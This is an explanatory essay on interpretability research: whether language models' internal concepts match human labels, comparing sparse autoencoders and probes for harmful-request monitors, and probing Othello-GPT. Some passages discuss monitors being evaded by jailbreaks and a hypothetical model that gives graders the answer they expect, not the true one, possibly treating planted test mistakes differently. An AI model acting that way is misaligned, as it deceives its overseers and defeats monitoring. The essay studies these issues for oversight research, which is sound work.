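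Some philosophers doubt that animals have concepts at all. Donald Davidson discussed a dog that barks up an oak tree after chasing a cat. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, the dog's behaviour doesn't show whether it believes the cat went up the oak or up the oldest tree. Researchers studying a neural network are better placed, because they can record its activations and intervene on them. But they can still face the same difficulty if two descriptions of a variable fit equally well on every input they try.

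Davidson also worked on the general problem of understanding a stranger, which he called radical interpretation. As *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) summarises it, the interpreter shares no language with the speaker, has no translator and can't ask for explanations. She has to form hypotheses about what the speaker means and test them against the events and objects around them.

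Davidson thought that an interpreter could get started only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. This principle seems to count against the commenter in the case of the 10,000 prompts, because an interpreter who followed it would probably credit the model with the ordinary concept of harmful intent and 100 mistakes, instead of a different concept and no mistakes. A pattern in the mistakes would favour the different concept, as the red patches did with the monkeys. For someone who only wants to predict refusals, knowing which 100 prompts are in dispute matters more than choosing between the two descriptions.

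David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies this tradition to AI. He compares Davidson's project with that of the philosopher David Lewis, who lets the interpreter use physical facts about a person to work out what the person believes and wants, so internal mechanisms can count as evidence. Chalmers adds a third version for computers. For a neural network, the interpreter would start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

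This supports the commenter's wish to look inside the model, but the activations are only some of the facts on Chalmers's list. A variable's values alone do not determine what it is about, so researchers would need facts about the requests and the world to tell "schmarmful intent" from "resembles the prompts in HarmBench". The project is also more ambitious than the search for a single concept, because it aims to find attitudes to whole propositions, such as a belief that the user is planning a burglary.

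### Do models' concepts differ from people's?

None of these comparisons shows that language models have unusual concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for evidence in what models write, by testing whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a rule that sorts texts into valid and invalid. An interpretation is any function *f* that gives each text a 1 (valid) or a 0 (invalid), and *f*\* is the correct one. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all human misunderstandings, and a minimal set of such questions is called a keystone. A model that answers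 the keystone correctly, but whose *f* still differs from *f*\*, has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend. If the label is *f*\*, schmarmful intent is an interpretation that differs from it on only 1% of prompts, and a test designed around human misunderstandings may include none of them.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used definitions as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate examples that met given conditions, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept.

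For concepts the models had defined correctly, the reported potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The generation and editing figures are ordinary error rates. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would represent chance, since guessing would get half the answers right. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong.

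The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises the study on several grounds. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The study had no human baseline, so it is unclear how large the same gap would be in people. Its examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The post also objects that the doubling makes the results look worse, but it then halves all three rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled. In game theory, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a generation rate of 1.00 with a standard error of 0, as one would expect if every attempt had failed, and halving that rate would wrongly reduce it to 50%.

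Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first of these objections. In a simulation, they credited models with passing the keystone only if the models both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. This improved later performance only modestly. They also listed errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. But such examples can't replace a human baseline, and the psychologists' majority verdicts on Reddit posts are a shaky standard for calling a model wrong.

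The commenter's first premise requires the model to have a concept that is different but stable, and errors alone don't establish that. Mancoridis and colleagues likewise distinguish a slightly misaligned but consistent understanding from an incoherent one. To tell the two apart, they asked each model to write examples and non-examples of a concept, then to classify them in a separate query. They doubled these error rates too. The table below gives the undoubled rates for the seven models that took both tests.

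| Model | Misclassified examples from the benchmark | Disagreed with its own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 6.5% |

Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o gave contradictory answers so often that a stable concept of their own is a poor explanation for their errors. DeepSeek-R1's answers conflicted with the benchmark's labels on nearly a quarter of the examples but with each other on only 2%, roughly what we would expect if it had a different but consistent concept. For psychological biases, its answers conflicted with the experts' on about 41% of the posts and never with each other. But the two tests used different examples. A model may write textbook cases that are easy for it to classify, while the benchmark included harder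 ones.

Some of the failures may have little to do with concepts. One task was to construct a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy had a specified probability, and a model that understood equilibrium could still get the arithmetic wrong. In another automated test, models answered questions and then graded their own answers. Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. Miscounting generations would explain this at least as well as a strange concept of cousins. The researchers describe the resulting rate of 0.62, or 31% before doubling, as a lower bound on potemkins, but that assumes such slips count as conceptual misunderstanding.

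More recent work on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know or believe, also suggests that models sometimes fail to use a concept they have. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares explicit questions with applied ones, such as how people will behave. On one benchmark, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. On another, the gap ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. Help in the prompt or further training recovered some of the lost performance, which would be surprising if the models had a different concept.

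In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer a reason why a model might explain a concept well but apply it badly. They argue that people who can explain something can usually also predict it and reason about it, so it makes sense to treat these abilities as signs of a single understanding. Language models, however, combine many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and others can override a sound one. On this account, a model that defines a sonnet correctly and then writes a bad one may still have a normal concept of a sonnet. This is also a problem for the commenter, because a model might have several overlapping variables related to harm and no single one that could be called "schmarmful intent".

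Two other studies come closer to the commenter's first premise because they describe consistent differences between models and people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how language models and people distinguish 15 emotions. The models drew sharper distinctions, and their answers were more consistent than people's across two ways of asking. They also agreed with one another more closely than random groups of human raters did. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts. They mentioned internal states less often than people do and abstract properties more often. Their answers correlated poorly with people's but well with one another's, and larger models' answers were no closer to people's.

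Both studies rely mainly on the models' answers, and neither is about harm. *The Grounding Gap* also reports contrary evidence. The models did reasonably well when rating properties instead of listing them, and SAEs for two Gemma 3 models had latents that responded selectively to the human categories. Those two models seem to represent the human categories internally even though their lists of properties do not reflect them. In the commenter's example, the model's internal concept differs from the human one, and its behaviour follows the internal concept.

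## When are the labels the right target?

A company that offers a chat model to the public usually runs a separate monitor that flags dangerous requests or replies. The company needs the monitor to catch requests that could lead to harm, whether or not the model sorts requests the same way. Matching the model's own concept of harm could even be a drawback, because the monitor would then miss the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Monitors are most useful when their mistakes differ from the model's, and training them on people's judgements is one way to achieve that.

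This is the strongest reason for Nanda's view that missing harmful intent counts against SAEs. In his exchange with Marks, he wrote that he would have been happy if SAEs had done only slightly worse than linear probes. The size of the gap bothered him because it suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He left open whether the SAEs were bad or the model had no such concept. A company choosing a monitor doesn't need to know which, since it would pick the linear probe in either case.

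### Label-trained probes in use

A monitor may depend very little on the concepts of the model it protects. In the system Goodfire built for Rakuten, the probes read the activations of a sidecar, a smaller model (Llama 3.1 8B) that processes the same messages in parallel with the model that writes the replies. The probes' outputs only have to match the labels, so the monitor doesn't use whatever concept of a phone number the main model has.

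Goodfire also prompted the same Llama model to find the personal information. The prompted model's F1 score was 51%, against 96% for the SAE probe on its activations. Much larger models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, could match the probe when prompted, but they cost between 10 and 500 times as much to run. The saving comes from using a small model, so it applies to ordinary probes as well as to those on SAE latents. All these figures are Goodfire's own. The company recommends fine-tuning a small model instead in some cases, but it says that with probes, a customer can add another to detect something new at almost no cost, without disturbing the existing ones.

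In the other deployed case, Google's misuse probes for Gemini, the researchers also trained on labels. They didn't need to work out Gemini's own concept of a cyberattack to redesign the probes.

Tillman and Mossing found a way to bring the label's category into the model's computation. They put the passage inside a prompt that asked whether it contained, say, violence, and then trained a probe on the resulting activations. In their tests, which were all offline, this "prompted probing" needed fewer labelled examples than ordinary probing and generalised well. It requires an extra run of the model, whereas an ordinary probe can reuse activations already computed. Where the extra run would take too much compute, they recommended probes on SAE latents over probes on raw activations, which is a point in favour of SAEs on a task with known labels.

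In prompted probing, the question changes the model's activations, so a category that is easy to read afterwards may have played no part when the model was simply answering the user. This is a problem for anyone trying to recover the model's own concept, but it need not matter to people building a monitor that only has to predict the labels.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of label-trained methods with SAEs, covering 500 concepts. It tests how well each method detects a concept in a text and how well it steers a model to include the concept in its replies. The tests use the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each.

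The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. In principle this favours SAEs, because every concept already had a latent with that description. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote replies that included it, and Gemma wrote ordinary replies that served as negative examples. Each label-trained method learned from 144 examples. The test set also contained hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might use "bank" to mean a financial institution.

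To test steering, the researchers changed Gemma's activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then gave the reply up to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | What it learns from | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
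|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | A description of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | Unlabelled text, then labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | Word counts in labelled examples | 0.914 | Not tested |
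| SAE latent chosen by its description | Unlabelled text | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Labels clearly beat the automatic descriptions at detection, but much of the gap seems to come from poor descriptions of the latents. When Wu and colleagues used labels to choose the latent, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the distance to the best method. So there was usually a latent that followed the concept fairly well, but selecting by description often picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues say that the descriptions lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor SAE scores.

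The bag-of-words classifier uses only word counts, not activations, yet it nearly matched the label-chosen latents, which is a reason to be cautious about the labels. Some of the concepts may have been easy to detect from vocabulary. A classifier could also have improved its score somewhat by telling two models' writing styles apart, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. The hard negatives limit this effect, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

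In most of the tests, half of the examples contained the concept. A monitor for dangerous requests has a much harder task because such requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will flag 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. Wu and colleagues tested conditions closer to these by adding 3,600 negative examples, which lowered the share of positives to about 1%. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the linear probe's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68 and the SAE's from 0.77 to 0.28. Label-trained methods still did better, but they all did worse than one would expect from their AUROC.

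The steering scores complicate the case for labels. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering, worse even than the SAE latents it had easily beaten at detection. Using labels to choose latents also made them much better at detection but no better at steering. A commenter on the DeepMind post had seen something similar in earlier experiments, where linear probe directions classified well but were useless for intervention, while differences of means worked for both. This matters to anyone who hopes the probe has found something the model relies on, but not to someone who only wants to detect a concept.

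### Is a probe interpretability at all?

Marks thinks that whether a probe counts as interpretability depends on how people use its direction. If they use the probe only as a classifier, he thinks they should count it as a non-interpretability baseline, much like a separate model fine-tuned for the same job. On his view, the comparison between dense and sparse probes showed an ordinary machine-learning method outperforming an interpretability method.

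When a simple method matches or beats SAEs on a task, Marks thinks people can conclude that the task was weaker evidence for SAEs than it had seemed, or that fewer tasks need interpretability of any kind. Which conclusion applies depends on the simple method. In a model-auditing exercise, semantic search of the training data turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs, and Marks took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability was less necessary there. But when Kantamneni and colleagues showed that linear probes could also reveal spurious correlations, he thought this was mostly evidence for another interpretability method over SAEs, because the researchers had inspected what the probe responded to.

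This makes Marks more critical than Nanda of interpretability as a whole, but less critical of SAEs. He says the harmful-intent experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a hypothesis about SAEs. He had never seen a strong reason to expect that they would. Nanda replied that the experiment was only one reason for his loss of confidence, and agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks.

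Marks accepts one kind of probing experiment as a fair test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a version of this by removing latents that looked irrelevant, and it helped only a little. But their classifiers could also be trained on ordinary labelled data, which worked well without human judgement. Marks is more interested in cases where such data doesn't exist.

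### What the human thinks and what the model thinks

In the same discussion, Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". His example is a model that might be giving either the answer it thinks is correct or the answer it expects the human to think is correct.

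Suppose that people grade the model's answers and that training rewards the answers they approve of.

| Question | What the grader believes | What the model has worked out | Can the grades separate the two ways of answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris | No, both give "Paris" |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | Canberra | Yes, but the grader would reward "Sydney" |
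| A question that nobody can check | A mistaken guess | The right answer | Yes in principle, but nobody knows which answer to label correct |

If the training data contain only questions like the first, a linear probe can't help. A developer could label each answer by whether it matches the grader's belief or the model's, but the labels would be identical. The same activations with the same labels give the same probe, no matter how many such questions the developer collects.

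Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned this into a general problem. Two classifiers always agree on *D*<sub>a</sub>, which is part of the full range of cases *D*, and a developer has to find out which one they have. In the hard version, the developer has no data from outside *D*<sub>a</sub>. In the relaxed version, they have unlabeled inputs from the rest of *D*. Marks proposes to judge a model by whether it does the intended kind of thinking, since its outputs can't show which classifier it is.

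In this case, even a developer who cares only about the outcome has to target the model's own variables. The developer wants correct answers, and whether an answer is correct is a fact about the world. But the available labels can't distinguish a model that aims at correct answers from one that aims at approval, so the developer has to look for the difference inside the model.

### SHIFT and the biographies

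Marks and his colleagues tried to show that this was possible with a technique called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They selected the training data so that gender predicted profession perfectly, for instance by including only female nurses and only male professors. A classifier could therefore do equally well in training by detecting either profession or gender, but gender no longer predicted profession in the test set.

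*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, sets out the procedure:

1. Find the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased data.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

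SHIFT only requires a person to recognise that a latent for "she" and "her" has nothing to do with nursing, so nobody has to supply biographies of male nurses or examples labelled by gender. In the original experiment, which used the very small model Pythia-70M, a classifier trained on the biased data got 63% of the unbiased test biographies right. SHIFT with further training raised this to 93%, as good as training on unbiased data.

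*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* then shows that a much simpler method works as well, which is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. The table gives accuracy overall and for the worst group, meaning the combination of gender and profession that the classifier labeled least accurately.

| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
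|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 latents judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 76% |
| Remove only the 10 at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Delete gendered words, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | Not reported |

The embedding is the list of values each token starts with before the first layer. The model has not yet combined tokens at that point, so latents there can respond only to individual tokens. Removing those 10 latents helped the worst group nearly as much as removing all 55, so SHIFT had succeeded largely by deleting words in a more elaborate way. Word deletion's best figure makes the comparison look more one-sided than it is, because the original SHIFT classifier worked at layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%, though a developer could choose layer 1 instead.

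The critique attributes the problem to the dataset rather than to SHIFT. It cites promising results from later tests of similar methods on harder data, but describes those tests as fairly artificial too. It suggests testing on concepts that matter for safety, such as flattery and correctness in a reward model, which scores answers during training.

Marks accepted the result. He said it lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on more complicated problems but left his conceptual argument intact. He had described SHIFT as one of only two techniques he knew of that could remove a known spurious correlation without labelled data to isolate it. Deleting words is a third for the biographies, since it needs no gender labels, just somebody who can write down "she", "her" and "Mrs". It works because English marks gender with a short list of words. Nobody could write such a list for "what the human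 thinks is correct", so the word-deletion result doesn't show that simple methods would work in the case Marks cares about, and SHIFT hasn't yet been shown to work there either.

The claim that SHIFT uses no isolating data is also open to doubt, because people interpret latents by looking at the texts that activate them, and those texts usually come from a large general collection. One reader of Marks's 2024 post pointed out that such a collection contains plenty of male nurses, so some of the missing data may enter through the interpretation. A member of the SHIFT team replied that the latents would be about as easy to interpret from the biased biographies alone. That seems likely for a latent that activates on "she", but less likely for a latent about what graders believe, if the available examples never show a grader who is wrong.

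### Could developers just make the data?

One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind post doubted that Marks's problem would come up in practice. The participant argued that if a developer is prepared to put a lot of work into interpretability, the fair comparison is with putting as much work into creating data that separate the two possibilities.

For the biographies, this objection is hard to answer, because a day's work would find enough male nurses. It also has some force for the model that might be telling people what they want to hear. The developer can ask questions with known answers, such as the capital of Australia, and tell the model that the person asking believes a wrong answer. If the model answers "Sydney" to people who believe the capital is Sydney and "Canberra" to everyone else, the developer has examples of both ways of answering and can label them and train a probe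 on them.

The difficulty is with questions that nobody can check. A probe trained on geography mistakes would have to detect, for example, a flaw in a long piece of code that no reviewer has noticed, and nobody could score the result of this out-of-distribution test. The model might also recognise deliberately planted mistakes and treat them differently from sincere ones. Made-up data can greatly reduce the problem, but it only helps with the hardest cases if the probe generalises to them, which people would have to take on trust. Interpretability has the same weakness to some degree, because people would also have to trust their reading of a latent in those cases.

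Neither side has run the experiment that would settle this. One team would spend a budget on making data, another would spend the same budget on interpretability, and the experiment would compare their results on cases whose answers only a third party knows.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues propose what looks like a compromise, with SAEs for discovering unknown concepts and simpler methods for acting on known ones. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, because they already know which concept to look for. It is an output when someone asks which concepts predict that a headline will attract clicks. The answer might be surprise, which is a familiar concept, but the researcher couldn't have said in advance that surprise was the answer.

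The division fits most of the results well. The tests on harmful intent, the 113 datasets and AxBench all began with a known concept, and SAEs did badly in all of them. The paper's explanation is also plausible. There are many other ways to act on a concept one can name, but few ways to list candidates one hasn't thought of. The paper doesn't claim the division is strict, and it mentions growing success for SAEs on known concepts. Rakuten's probes are an example.

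But Marks's cases don't fit either half. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on gender knows which concept to look for and lacks only labelled examples. The table therefore separates knowing the concept from having labelled examples of it.

| Task | Does the developer know the concept? | Do labelled examples isolate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag personal information | Yes | Yes |
| Remove gender from the biased classifier | Yes | Not in the biased data |
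| Tell "what the human thinks" from "what I think" | Yes | Only where people know the answer |
| Find out why some headlines attract clicks | No | No |
| Find out where the model's concept of harm departs from the label | Only roughly | No |

Labels are clearly the right target in the first row. In the next two rows, Marks and his critic disagree about how often developers will lack data, and knowing the concept doesn't settle their disagreement.

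The row about headlines shows another gap in the truce, because an SAE can help explain why people click without necessarily showing how any model thinks. In their own work, Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful mainly for investigating the dataset, and they noted that one could do this with an SAE from a different model. So success at discovery does not establish that SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, which was the hope behind "schmarmful intent".

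SAEs used for discovery should also be compared with simpler methods. Simpler methods matched SAEs at finding faults in data when Kantamneni and colleagues tried them. In the thread with Marks, another participant compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. The participant wrote that such methods can give a quick first impression, but that once someone has a hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably test it better. Marks largely agreed.

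### When the labels are wrong

Nanda's argument is about detecting real harm, and labels are only a substitute for that. The substitute can fail because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Suppose two companies label the same 1,000 requests to build monitors, and they disagree only about the 80 that ask for violent fiction, which one company allows and the other doesn't. A monitor that reproduces the first company's labels perfectly will match the second company's on only 92% of requests. Neither company has made a mistake, so a high score always depends on whose rules produced the labels.

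Careless mistakes are easier to deal with than disagreements about the rules. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

If all three labellers follow the same bad instruction, voting doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake. Similarly, a probe can average out some random errors in its training labels, but it will learn a consistent one. Goodfire deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of its examples of personal information and found that SAE probes performed better than probes on raw activations, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage when they flipped labels. Both experiments used random errors, so they don't show how either kind of probe would perform if the labellers shared a misunderstanding of the rules.

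A probe trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong feature, because training favors any feature that separates the two sets of examples. If most of the harmful requests contain words like "bomb" or "poison" and few of the harmless ones do, a probe can separate most of the examples by tracking those words. Every label used to train the classifier on biased biographies was correct, but it scored only 63% once gender stopped predicting the profession. Word counts alone score 0.914 on AxBench, so a slightly higher score there can't show that a probe has learned anything beyond word counts.

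Harmfulness probes have failed in this way outside their training data, by flagging harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. The remedy is to collect harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful prompts that sound innocent. Smith and colleagues did some of this by adding jailbreaks and innocent instructions to their prompts, which may partly explain why their probe did so well on new ones. But they could only include the ways of disguising harm they had thought of, and people who write jailbreaks keep inventing others.

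## How can one tell which concept a model uses?

It is hard to tell how far a model's own concept of harm departs from the labels, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every prompt that might be harmful. Board games avoid this difficulty because the rules determine what is on every square after every move. Researchers can therefore produce millions of correct labels and compare them with what a model computes. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on a small transformer that learned Othello.

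Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the model learned to predict the next square. The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, at 0.02%.

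Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the model keeps track of the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the risk that the non-linear probes in Li and colleagues' study might compute the board themselves from a record of the moves. On an untrained network, these probes got about 25% of the squares wrong, so they could not compute the board from just any activations that reflect the moves. But a trained network might record the moves in a form that makes the board easier to compute.

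### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and "yours" for the opponent's discs.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
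| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer model and got almost the same result, with 75.8% for colours and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

A little algebra explains the difference. Let *t* be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then *c* = *m* × *t*:

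| Turn | Disc | *m* | *t* | *c* = *m* × *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | Yours | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t*. A linear probe for colour computes *am + bt + k* and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. Getting both black rows right requires *a + b + k* > 0 and −*a − b + k* > 0, which together imply *k* > 0. Getting both white rows right requires −*a + b + k* < 0 and *a − b + k* < 0, which together imply *k* < 0, so no choice of weights works for all four rows. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can multiply *m* by *t*. If the model had also computed colour as a separate direction, the linear probe would have found it.

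A probe can score 75% with almost no information about colour. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about 77%.

The network's attention heads also provide evidence for "mine" and "yours", and this evidence doesn't depend on a probe. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones in a transformer. Both Nanda's team and Hazineh's found heads that attended only to the current player's past moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's.

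Othello-GPT is therefore a clear example of a model whose concepts differ from those of the people who study it. Anyone relying on a linear probe for colour would have concluded that it had no usable representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Nanda's 2025 defence of labels is compatible with this, because he then wanted to detect something that people care about, rather than to understand a network as he had in 2023.

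But "black" and "mine" are much further apart than "harmful" and "schmarmful" intent. They agree whenever it is black's turn and disagree whenever it is white's, so their correlation is about zero, and a probe for the wrong one fails badly. If the model's concept agreed with the label on 99% of prompts, a probe for the label would not fail this way. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent showed no sign of a mismatch as large as Othello's, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

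### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its record of the board to predict moves, Li and colleagues changed that record and observed the predictions. They stopped the model partway through a game, picked a disc, and adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe classified it as the opposite colour, then let the model continue. They took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. In half of their 2,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, so it could not have appeared in training. The edits worked in these cases too, with an average of 0.06 errors.

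Nanda and colleagues made a simpler edit. They took the direction their linear probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and added it to the activations at every layer.

| Edit | Average errors after flipping a disc | Average errors after erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Adjust activations with the non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Add the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

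The first row compares the model's ordinary predictions with the edited board, so it shows how many errors there would be if the edit had no effect.

The edits show that the model uses information about the board, but they are weaker evidence of whether it uses colour or ownership. The non-linear edits relied on colour labels and worked nearly as well. On any single turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from mine to yours, or from yours to mine. The argument for ownership is that one fixed direction per square works on every turn, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse after each move.

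This holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

Othello also gives a fairer test of SAEs than harmful intent does, because Othello-GPT has directions for the board state that both match the labels and steer its moves. In 2024, Huben and colleagues reported that an SAE trained on Othello-GPT found only 9 of the 180 board features that label-trained probes could find. A mismatch between the labels and the model's concepts is a poor explanation for that result. However, it was an early SAE, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found one use for newer designs in detecting illegal moves without labels. Their detector measures how far the activations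 shift from one move to the next. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight kinds of SAE.

### Decodable but not used

Hazineh and colleagues found cases where a probe could read the board from the model's activations, but editing those activations didn't change the model's predictions. They considered two possible moves in the same game, edited the activations after one of them to match the board after the other, and checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. Unlike Nanda's team, they edited one layer at a time. In the eight-layer model, edits in the middle layers often worked, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, even though linear probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer.

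They also trained a model with only one layer, which still played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could recover most of the board from its activations, but editing the board representation in those activations did not steer its moves.

Both results make sense if the board information appears too late for the model to use. In a one-layer model, the only step after the layer is a weighted sum that turns the activations into predictions. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, such as a white disc between two black ones, and a weighted sum can't check for combinations. The layer must therefore have computed the legal moves in parallel with the board state rather than from it. Likewise, a high probe score in the last layers of the larger model shows only that the activations still contain the board state.

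A model may use a piece of information even if editing it doesn't change the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers may still read what earlier layers wrote, or that the network may repair its computation after an edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. Changing one entry has little effect if the same information is written elsewhere on the page. Researchers can address this by editing every layer, but *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains models on several variants of Othello, cautions that this may be too strong an intervention.

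### Moves before the board

If Othello-GPT always computed its moves from the board, it would have to compute the board first. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal.

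One explanation is that the endgame allows short cuts. Most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so the model may do well by combining "empty" with some simple fact about a square's surroundings. But the model still uses its representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited that representation after move 30, the average error fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough prediction in its early layers and uses the board to refine it later.

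*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses short logical rules, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", to describe some of the neurons involved. Such rules fit 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. To test the rules, the researchers picked a pattern that makes a particular square legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. They then compared positions where that pattern made the square legal with positions where a different pattern did.

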